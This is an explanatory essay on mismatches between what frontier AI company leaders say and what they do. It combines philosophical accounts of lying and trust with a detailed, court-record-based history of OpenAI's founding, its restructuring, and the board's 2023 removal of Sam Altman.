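# The gap between what AI company leaders say and what they do, and what it means for AI governance

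## What counts as a gap between word and conduct

The leaders of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models often speak in public about how dangerous the technology could become, how carefully their company handles it, which laws they would welcome and why they entered the field. A gap between word and conduct is a mismatch between what one of these leaders says, in public or to those overseeing them, and what the leader or the company does or privately plans. Since 2015, lawsuits, leaks and reporting have brought a series of alleged gaps to light, and directors, legislators and others who rely on these leaders' statements have had to decide how far to trust them.

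A case from May 2024 illustrates the difficulty. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said the company had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published corporate documents that contained similar powers and had Altman's signature on them. The signature is evidence that he had the chance to know, but it does not prove that he read the clause or remembered it.

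### The companies and their boards

These disputes repeatedly involve five frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with Altman, started xAI in 2023 and has since merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company.

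A chief executive has to convince the board of directors first. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, and can dismiss them. It also approves the largest transactions and can demand documents or hire outside lawyers to investigate. But the board does not run the company from day to day, and most directors have other jobs, so they learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. A chief executive who misleads the board therefore undermines the oversight meant to catch such behavior.

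Companies differ in whose interests their directors must protect. Directors of an ordinary company must mainly protect the shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI developed under the control of a nonprofit, whose board had final authority over the profit-making company. In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, but it reinstated him within days. A board's formal powers can also have little practical effect. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so its directors could hardly remove him against his will.

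### Four kinds of statement

Altman's reply to Vox contained two claims of fact, one about what the company had done and one about what he knew. A claim of fact is false if it was untrue when the speaker made it, so the useful evidence shows how things stood at that time. It includes ledgers, test logs, messages and the memories of people who were there. A leader who tells the board that a safety review has cleared a new model is making the same kind of claim, and someone with access to the evidence can often settle it in an afternoon. Claims about what the leader knew take longer to settle, because they require evidence of what information the leader received and when.

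A promise concerns the speaker's future conduct, so it can be broken only later, when the promised act falls due and the speaker doesn't do it. Showing that a company broke a promise requires the wording, a date or triggering condition, and proof of what the company did. Promises include voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep, and much of a company's safety framework, which is its published rules for testing models for severe risks and for responding to any it finds. Some promises are much easier to break than others. A company can clearly break a promise to publish its test results on the day of release, but it can hardly break a promise to take safety seriously, which is a good reason to give it little credit for making that promise.

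A stated position on policy, such as support for a licensing agency, commits the leader to less. Evidence of a gap could come from the company's private efforts to influence lawmakers, such as draft amendments, lobbying letters and money for candidates. A leader who favours regulation in general but fights one bill may simply think the bill is bad. The mismatch is much clearer when the company privately works against a measure during the same months that its leader publicly endorses it.

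Leaders' claims about their own motives ("I am doing this for humanity, not for the money") are the hardest to test. Most people act from several motives at once and are poor judges of their own, so getting rich does not refute the claim. Better evidence comes from what a leader did when the stated motive and profit required different choices, and from what the leader wrote privately at the time. Lawsuits are so useful to outsiders because in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, people have to produce messages they never expected strangers to read.

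### Lies, broken promises and inconsistency

A false statement is not necessarily a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. A chief executive who repeats a subordinate's wrong figure in good faith has therefore not lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery because he believes his comrade is hiding somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. Under this definition the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true.

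The same definition leaves out a good deal of deception. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement made to mislead, and it is not a lie because Mary believes what she says. Saying nothing is not a lie either, since silence normally makes no statement. Some philosophers reject these limits and count any deliberate deception as lying. For supervising a company, whether something counts as a lie probably matters less than the chief executive's duty to give the board the information it needs to do its job. A chief executive who palters, or keeps quiet about something important, can fail badly in that duty without lying.

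Breaking a promise is not lying either. The philosopher Neri Marsili (2016) argues in *Lying by promising* that a promise is a lie only if the speaker intends not to keep it or believes that they will not. Later events can therefore show that a promise was broken, but proving a lie requires evidence of what the speaker intended or believed when making it. Marsili also points out, in *Lying and Insincerity*, that insincerity comes in degrees when a speaker is unsure. If a leader promises a safeguard while privately giving it a one-in-three chance of surviving the next budget round, it is not obvious whether the promise is a lie.

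Inconsistency is the weakest of the charges. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) defines misalignment between words and deeds as a description of behaviour, not a judgement of character, and treats it as a matter of degree. Its example is Ron Shaich, the former head of the restaurant chain Panera Bread, who spoke up for workers' rights and then replaced many cashiers with machines. That was somewhat inconsistent, but it would have been far more so had he promised never to lay off a cashier. On this account, observers call such a mismatch hypocrisy when they think the person was claiming an undeserved moral benefit, such as looking virtuous or earning trust without making the necessary sacrifices. The idea fits AI leaders rather well, because a reputation for taking the dangers seriously can help a company recruit researchers and get a hearing from legislators.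 It is therefore worth asking whether the company's conduct has earned that reputation.

### Innocent explanations

Leaders sometimes change their minds, as they should in a field that moves this fast. But a change of mind doesn't explain the gap if a leader's private view changed first and the public statements continued as before. Observers seem to take the order of events into account. In one experiment that Effron and colleagues describe, participants judged a student who promoted safe sex and then failed to practise it more harshly than one who did the same things in the opposite order, apparently because they thought the second student had changed for the better.

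Circumstances can also change, as when a rival releases a comparable model, money runs short, or a new law forbids what the company had planned. Such a change is a better excuse if nobody could have foreseen it. Competition was foreseeable from the beginning, so a company that promised restraint without an exception for competitors has a weaker excuse when a competitor appears.

A duty of secrecy may stop a leader from explaining. Companies have to keep personal data, unpatched security flaws and the terms of some contracts confidential, and lawyers tell executives to keep quiet during litigation. These reasons can justify silence towards the public, but seldom towards the board, and they do not justify a false statement.

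Vague wording can make a listener see a gap where none exists. If a leader says that a company will devote "significant resources" to safety, one listener may expect a fifth of the budget and another a small team. Drafts and internal emails can show what the speaker meant. They can also show that someone was being evasive and chose the vague phrase to make it easier to back out later.

Finally, the leader may not have known what subordinates did, which was Altman's answer about the equity provision. In companies with thousands of staff, chief executives never hear about much of what happens. Signatures, meeting minutes and a deposition (sworn questioning of a witness before trial) can help show whether the leader knew. A leader who really didn't know wasn't lying, but may still have been obliged to know, and Altman himself said that he should have known.

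People who judge these explanations are not neutral. Effron and colleagues cite research in which partisans saw less inconsistency in the contradictory statements of their own party's politicians. They suggest that this is partly because people can describe the same behaviour in general or specific terms. William Bennett, a former US education secretary and the editor of *The Book of Virtues*, gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics said he had preached virtue and practised vice, while his defenders replied that he had never spoken against gambling in particular. People who already like or dislike an AI company can do much the same, because "they promised safety and shipped a dangerous product" and "they promised certain tests and ran them" can both describe one release. An effective remedy is to quote the exact words and compare them with the exact act.

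### Why a leader's word weighs more in AI

Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they cannot examine unreleased models, and they usually cannot see the results of a company's internal tests or how much computing power its safety researchers received. The company's account of these matters is often the only one. For years governments also relied heavily on voluntary commitments, so much of AI governance depended on believing what companies said about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent checks that draw on non-public information, and describes the alternative as companies "grading their own homework".

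Sociologists described the general problem long before there were frontier AI companies. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations have elaborate policies that bear little relation to their daily work. They argued that policies, job titles and departments coordinate the work but also make the organisation look proper to outsiders, which brings it legitimacy and resources. These two purposes conflict, because an efficient organisation inspects its work closely, but if a policy exists mainly for show, close inspection only publicises the mismatch. So the organisation separates its formal structure from its activity and inspects the work less closely, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They gave the example of hospitals, which undertake to treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure.

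They expected the pattern where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, and gave research and development units as one example. AI safety work seems likely to show the same pattern, because a catastrophe that did not happen is hard to measure, and a company without a safety framework now looks irresponsible, regardless of what such a framework would do in practice.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) applies the idea to technology companies and distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. Suppose a framework requires a test for dangerous capabilities. If the company skips the test, the gap is between policy and practice. If it runs the test faithfully but the test could not detect the danger, the gap is between means and ends, because the company has followed its policy and the policy still protects no one. The company breaks a promise only in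 the first case, though the second may be just as dangerous.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which concerns product managers working with generative AI, points to barriers such as unclear mandates and performance metrics that leave ethics out. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence people display in decoupled organisations is "in no way fraudulent", since staff often work hard behind the façade to make things turn out well. They also noted that boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value rather than inspect. Their theory is based largely on schools and hospitals, so it cannot establish that any particular AI company behaves this way, but it does suggest looking at a company's overseers as well as its leader.

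Companies appear to benefit from promising good conduct until someone checks whether they followed through. Effron and colleagues cite a study in which shareholders rewarded companies for announcing governance reforms whether or not the companies went on to adopt them. In another study they cite, firms that had backdated stock options suffered a larger fall in share price if their earlier good works had been in governance than if they had been in other areas.

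### Behavioural integrity

*Behavioral Integrity* (Simons, 2002) defines behavioural integrity as the match employees perceive between a manager's words and deeds. It covers both whether managers keep their promises and whether they act on the values they profess. The term is narrower than "integrity" in ordinary speech, since a manager who announces ruthless plans and carries them out would score well.

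Simons, McLean Parks and Tomlinson (2018), in *The Benefits of Walking Your Talk*, surveyed 6,800 workers at 76 American hotels of the same brand and combined the answers with the hotels' operational and financial data. Hotels whose workers saw their managers as matching words with deeds, a quality called behavioural integrity, had lower staff turnover, more satisfied guests and higher profits. Differences in behavioural integrity accounted for 13% of the variance in profitability across hotels, which is a lot for one trait of management. Trust in managers, commitment to the employer and willingness to do more than the job required explained part of the link. The direction of cause is less certain, since a profitable hotel can more easily afford to keep its managers' promises. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that behavioural integrity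 has a stronger effect on trust than moral integrity does.

Behavioural integrity is a perception, so two people can judge the same manager differently. In a survey of 1,944 employees at 107 hotels, which Effron and colleagues summarise, Black employees rated the same managers lower than white employees did. The researchers favoured the explanation that experience of prejudice had made the Black employees quicker to notice real mismatches between words and actions. If so, the lower ratings were better informed. Hotel staff also see their managers every week, whereas the public has very little evidence for judging the head of an AI company, whom it sees mostly in interviews and at hearings. Even a board may meet only a few times a year.

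### Trust in proportion to evidence

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that rebuilding trust, which people worried about AI scandals often say companies must do, is the wrong aim. Trust helps the person who gives it only when they place it well, and swindlers also try to increase it. Trust is an attitude that pollsters can easily measure, whereas trustworthiness is a fact about a person or institution and is hard to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill advises looking for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, and asking whether a particular claim is true or whether someone will keep a particular commitment, rather than whether they are trustworthy overall.

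Engineers have terms for this. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them, and both do damage. For example, crews have followed a faulty navigation system until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators have rejected controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See add that trust should shift noticeably when the capability shifts, and that it should attach to particular functions instead of the whole machine. Their idea also applies fairly well to people, and a similar one has reached AI governance. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, report that Busuioc and Maggetti argue against maximising trust as a goal in itself and for calibrated trust, grounded in accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness.

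Calibrated trust in AI leaders means trusting each statement in proportion to the evidence that it is trustworthy. In the equity case, an auditor with access to OpenAI's share records could check whether the company had ever taken back vested equity, but those records would not show what Altman knew. Someone who had seen that the records showed no such case could reasonably accept his claim about the company's conduct, suspend judgement on his claim about what he knew, and ask for the emails.

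## 2015 to 2022: OpenAI's founding promises and private plans

OpenAI's founders were emailing each other about money, control and openness months before OpenAI existed, and much of that correspondence is now public. OpenAI released some of it to defend itself against Musk, who sued in 2024, and Musk's lawyers obtained more through discovery. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarised the evidence in January 2026, when she denied OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw). A judge considering such a request has to read the evidence in the other side's favour, so her summary doesn't settle any of the disputed points.

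### The founding statement

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company working for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever directed research. Donors had committed $1 billion.

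Only part of this was a promise. The sentence calling OpenAI a nonprofit was true, but it did not commit OpenAI to staying one. The line about patents was a real promise, while the one about publishing was weak, because a company can encourage papers in general and still hold back important ones. The founders also hedged in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a court filing. They said they would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing means releasing code for anyone to use. In April 2020 OpenAI changed the wording to "seek to distribute" the technology.

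The announcement exists in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it the same day, and in that copy OpenAI wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The page now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". If anything, the omission hurts OpenAI, since the older wording gave it a better excuse for not sharing everything.

From the start, the founders had privately considered mixing charity and profit. In May 2015, Altman first proposed to Musk that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works" (TechEmails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). That November, Musk replied to Altman's plan for a nonprofit that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released in December 2024. It is not dishonest to weigh two structures and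 announce the one you choose.

Weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024 as proof that Musk had never expected it to give everything away, and the emails are convincing on that point. But the main text of OpenAI's post cuts Sutskever's sentence short. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* gives the rest, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". So the public, including the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, heard that openness followed from being a nonprofit, while the research director saw it partly as a temporary recruiting tool. This is probably the clearest gap between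 OpenAI's public promises and private plans in the founding period, and it involves Musk as well as Sutskever.

OpenAI also received far less than the $1 billion it announced. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, of which Musk gave roughly $38 million. The announcement was defensible at the time if Musk meant his offer, since a pledge to make up the difference is a kind of commitment, but the public heard a figure more than seven times what OpenAI received.

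### The 2017 talks about a for-profit

By 2017 the founders had decided that donations could not pay for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do virtually any intellectual task a person can. In July Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost somewhat under $10 billion. On 13 July Brockman noted after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed keeping the nonprofit until the end of the year and having a for-profit company take over in 2018. In August an OpenAI program beat the best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step.

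They then fell out over who would control the new company. Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of it. OpenAI says Musk explained on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", adding that this would change quickly as the board grew. Two days later Musk's wealth manager, on his instructions, registered a public benefit corporation (the founders' "B-corp"). OpenAI says Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

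On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They feared that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that the idea of financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

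Musk replied within minutes that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. Neither of them promised that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm, and a claim to be enthusiastic is hard to disprove. But Musk had just made his funding conditional on a commitment, so he could reasonably take these replies as more than politeness.

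### Brockman's notes and the meeting of 6 November

Brockman kept private notes, which Musk's side calls a diary. Passages became public in January 2026 in newly unsealed court documents (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*). In September 2017 Brockman had written that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics". This is hard to reconcile with the "Honest Thoughts" email, which told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever were happy to give up the equity. But the same email also admitted that money was influencing them.

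Musk's court filing and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) both quote the notes for 6 November, and OpenAI's selection is longer. In it, the day starts with Altman telling Brockman and Sutskever that if they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could live with either. He and Brockman had breakfast and concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Brockman then wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He drafted something they could say instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Further down he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not imagine turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a nasty fight, in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we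 weren't honest with him in the end".

At the meeting with Musk that followed, Brockman and Altman assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). Brockman himself recorded something milder, that "we wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise ...". Altman's part in the meeting is unclear, because the judge names Brockman and Sutskever as the ones who presented the fundraising plans, and the written assurances she quotes from Altman date from September. Afterwards Brockman reflected that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should flip to a for-profit.

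The meaning of Brockman's line about a lie depends heavily on whether he wrote it before or after he spoke to Musk. Roytburg puts it after, which makes it close to a confession. In OpenAI's longer text, the line comes before Brockman's notes of what Musk said, and he seems instead to be working out which sentence he could not honestly use. The second reading seems better supported, though OpenAI also chose which passages to print. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* wrongly reports that Brockman described his public commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie", omitting his "if".

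OpenAI replies that Musk cherry-picked. It says he demanded in October that Brockman and Sutskever "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and promising not to poach staff. By its account, they never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert anyway. "No one ever lied to Elon," the company wrote, and Brockman later testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

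The charge of cherry-picking is correct in at least one instance. According to Musk's filing, he insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". But according to the call notes from September, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic and also a B-corp or an ordinary company.

The rest of the reply is only partly convincing. It explains the line about a lie well, and the remark about dishonesty also concerns a conversion that had not happened yet. OpenAI also says the preference for a B-corp was no secret from Musk, but the B-corp it describes discussing with Zilis that October included him, while Brockman's notes are about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". If Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they wanted to raise money for the nonprofit, and left out that they had decided over breakfast they would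 rather have something else, they were paltering, or misleading him with a true statement.

Still, they had not yet decided on the structure they preferred. The same day's notes rank a well-funded nonprofit second, after the B-corp and ahead of quitting. In January 2018 the founders discussed selling digital tokens to raise $10 billion, which OpenAI says Musk supported at first and then rejected. On 31 January Brockman wrote to him that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was their biggest tool. He was promising at most to try, and in the same email he mentioned a "very large appetite for investments" among the people they had approached. On 11 February Zilis told Musk that the leadership was "still not sure whether they'll stay a non-profit", in a message quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. Musk, who had wanted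 OpenAI to merge into his car company Tesla, left the board nine days later. TheZvi doubts Altman's candour on other matters, but in *OpenAI #16* he finds Altman's account of the split more accurate than Musk's.

### The capped-profit company

Within weeks of Musk's resignation, Altman was telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

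In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) publicly announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. In a limited partnership like this one, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners have a financial stake and little say. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Limited partners' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round of investors. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

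The board and the contracts were meant to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit's directors controlled the LP, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the LP's duty to OpenAI's published charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for instance over a payout.

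These are far better promises than those of 2015, because anyone with the contracts and board minutes could check them. OpenAI did leave itself room to depart from them, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

The announcement also left out the total size of the profit cap and the full extent of what the nonprofit transferred. A witness speaking for OpenAI later testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", all of which had to go to investors and employees before the nonprofit received the excess. The nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit side. OpenAI told the public that the LP now employed most of its staff, and Altman sent Musk a term sheet in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March. Musk answered neither, and later asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no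 financial interest. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer. When presenting the draft, Altman had written that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". That is fair as a warning about risk, but it is an odd way to describe a company whose first backers could make 100 times their money.

No voting rule could make the board's control secure. The directors could overrule the executives, but most of the charity's people and technology had moved to the company the board was supposed to control, and three of the eight directors worked there.

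### Microsoft and the Amodei group

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with rights to profits of up to $20 billion. Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to the nonprofit and the LP. It also received a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. At the time, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation still said it would seek to open-source technology.

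In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao claims that Dario Amodei, then a senior research leader at OpenAI, and other colleagues who worried about safety found that Microsoft's access went beyond what Altman had told them. They feared that OpenAI might be unable to hold back a dangerous model because it had already promised Microsoft the technology, and they began to doubt Altman's honesty. Amodei and several of these colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

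Hao is well placed to report this. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes her as one of the few journalists to gain access to the company's inner world. But the claim compares the Microsoft contract with what Altman said about it. The court record now shows some of the contract, while the evidence for what he said is mainly the recollections of people who went on to run a competitor. Shortly before the book appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had taken part in only two books about itself, neither of them Hao's, and that some people were intent on twisting things. He did not address the point about Microsoft. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that dislike of the Microsoft deal was not why the group left, though he said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. So the complaint may well be accurate even if it was not the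 reason they left.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, and one of the objectives was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". In 2019 OpenAI had told the public that this control put the mission first. Like the B-corp in 2017, this was only a plan, and the restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025 kept the nonprofit in control, at least formally. Donors and staff who had relied on the 2019 announcement would surely have wanted to know about the 2022 plan.

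### What a donor could legally expect

Musk had much less legal recourse than he thought, according to Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago. He told Roytburg that people who dislike what a charity does after they donate can generally only stop giving, unless the charity committed fraud by lying to get the donation. Charities may own profitable businesses, so Brunson thought Musk would need an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary, and he doubted that any email contained one. None of the assurances from 2017 and 2018 comes close to that wording.

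The judge took a broader view of donors' rights. She thought someone who gives for a specific purpose may sue to enforce it, even if the purpose is as broad as supporting medical research at a hospital. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI replied that the money came without restrictions and that its tax filings had never reported any. The judge thought the evidence could support either side. According to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took her earlier ruling, in March 2025, to mean that she thought "there might well be a charitable trust" but needed more evidence.

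California fraud law is close to Marsili's account of lying promises. A person who promises something implies that they intend to do it, so promising without that intention can count as misrepresenting a fact. This is why Brockman's notes matter legally, and the judge wrote that they "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. Musk also had to show that he relied on the assurances he was given. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being swindled, and his quarterly gifts of $5 million stopped that year. His payments after leaving the board, just under $10 million, went towards OpenAI's office space, so even if the assurances were false, OpenAI gained mostly rent from them. A jury found in 2026 that he had sued too late, which left open whether anyone had deceived him.

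## 2023: OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman and takes him back

Musk could stop donating when he lost faith in Altman and Brockman, but he had no authority over them once he had left the board. The nonprofit's directors had that authority, and on Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been candid with them. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

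### What the directors had noticed

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, and Brockman was the chairman. The independent directors, who held no OpenAI equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

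McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" that the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. In a deposition shown to jurors in Musk's lawsuit, she said the structure could work only if management kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She came to doubt that the directors could trust what Altman told them. Toner joined in late 2021. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a panel the two companies had created to review risky models before release. She said of her time as a director, "I was used to the board not being informed about things" (Local News Matters, 2026).

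Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, also had concerns, including one about a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. They disclosed that interest and did not vote, as directors with a conflict of interest should. But Helion had not yet shown that it could produce fusion energy at scale, and Zilis thought the deal was "super out of left field".

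Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He later testified that he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only when several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. He and the independent directors then had four of the six votes. The board was a weak safeguard because its ability to act against its chief executive depended on which directors happened to have resigned.

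In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety rules. Altman told her he was concerned about the paper while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner has since accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). By her account, he made the false statements to other people, so her knowledge of them is second-hand. Sutskever also objected to the paper. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. That same autumn, he sent her the case for dismissing Altman.

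### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the decision started when Sutskever confided his concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Sutskever talked to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. In October 2025, Sutskever told Musk's lawyers under oath what he did next. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of that testimony.

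Sutskever wrote a memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He thought the board should dismiss Altman, and the directors knew his opinion of Altman before they received the memo.

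Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Both precautions make sense if Sutskever was right about Altman, but they also meant that Altman never had a chance to point out any mistakes in the memo. Sutskever sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

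Sutskever confirmed that the memo about Altman ran to 52 pages, while later reporting has put the material at about 70. That reporting followed a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The two figures probably count different things. The 52 pages are a single court exhibit about Altman, and the Brockman memo could account for the rest, but this is a guess because Sutskever's lawyers had not handed over that memo when he testified.

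### How strong the evidence was

A message written at the time is usually better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation, and a person who took part in the conversation is a better witness than one who heard about it later. By these standards, the evidence for the complaints against Altman varied widely in strength.

The most serious allegation concerned safety approvals. Murati testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, Futurism reported. Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, with screenshots from Murati. In its heading, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had been OpenAI's top lawyer. Toner testified that, in a separate conversation, Altman told the board that GPT-4 Turbo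 needed no safety review. OpenAI released the model in November 2023, by her account without a review.

The evidence therefore consists of two first-hand accounts of two conversations, and some messages from the time. But a false statement about what the lawyers thought could be a misunderstanding, and neither woman could know what Altman believed. Sutskever was a much weaker witness on this point. He never spoke to Kwon, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the safety panel, he said he didn't know, though he had earlier thought he did. The board could probably have settled most of this before voting by checking the panel's records and talking to Kwon.

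A false claim about a safety review matters even if the model was harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely telling others that the model didn't need one. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its lawyers would prove the facts, but his point about a board's duty still seems right.

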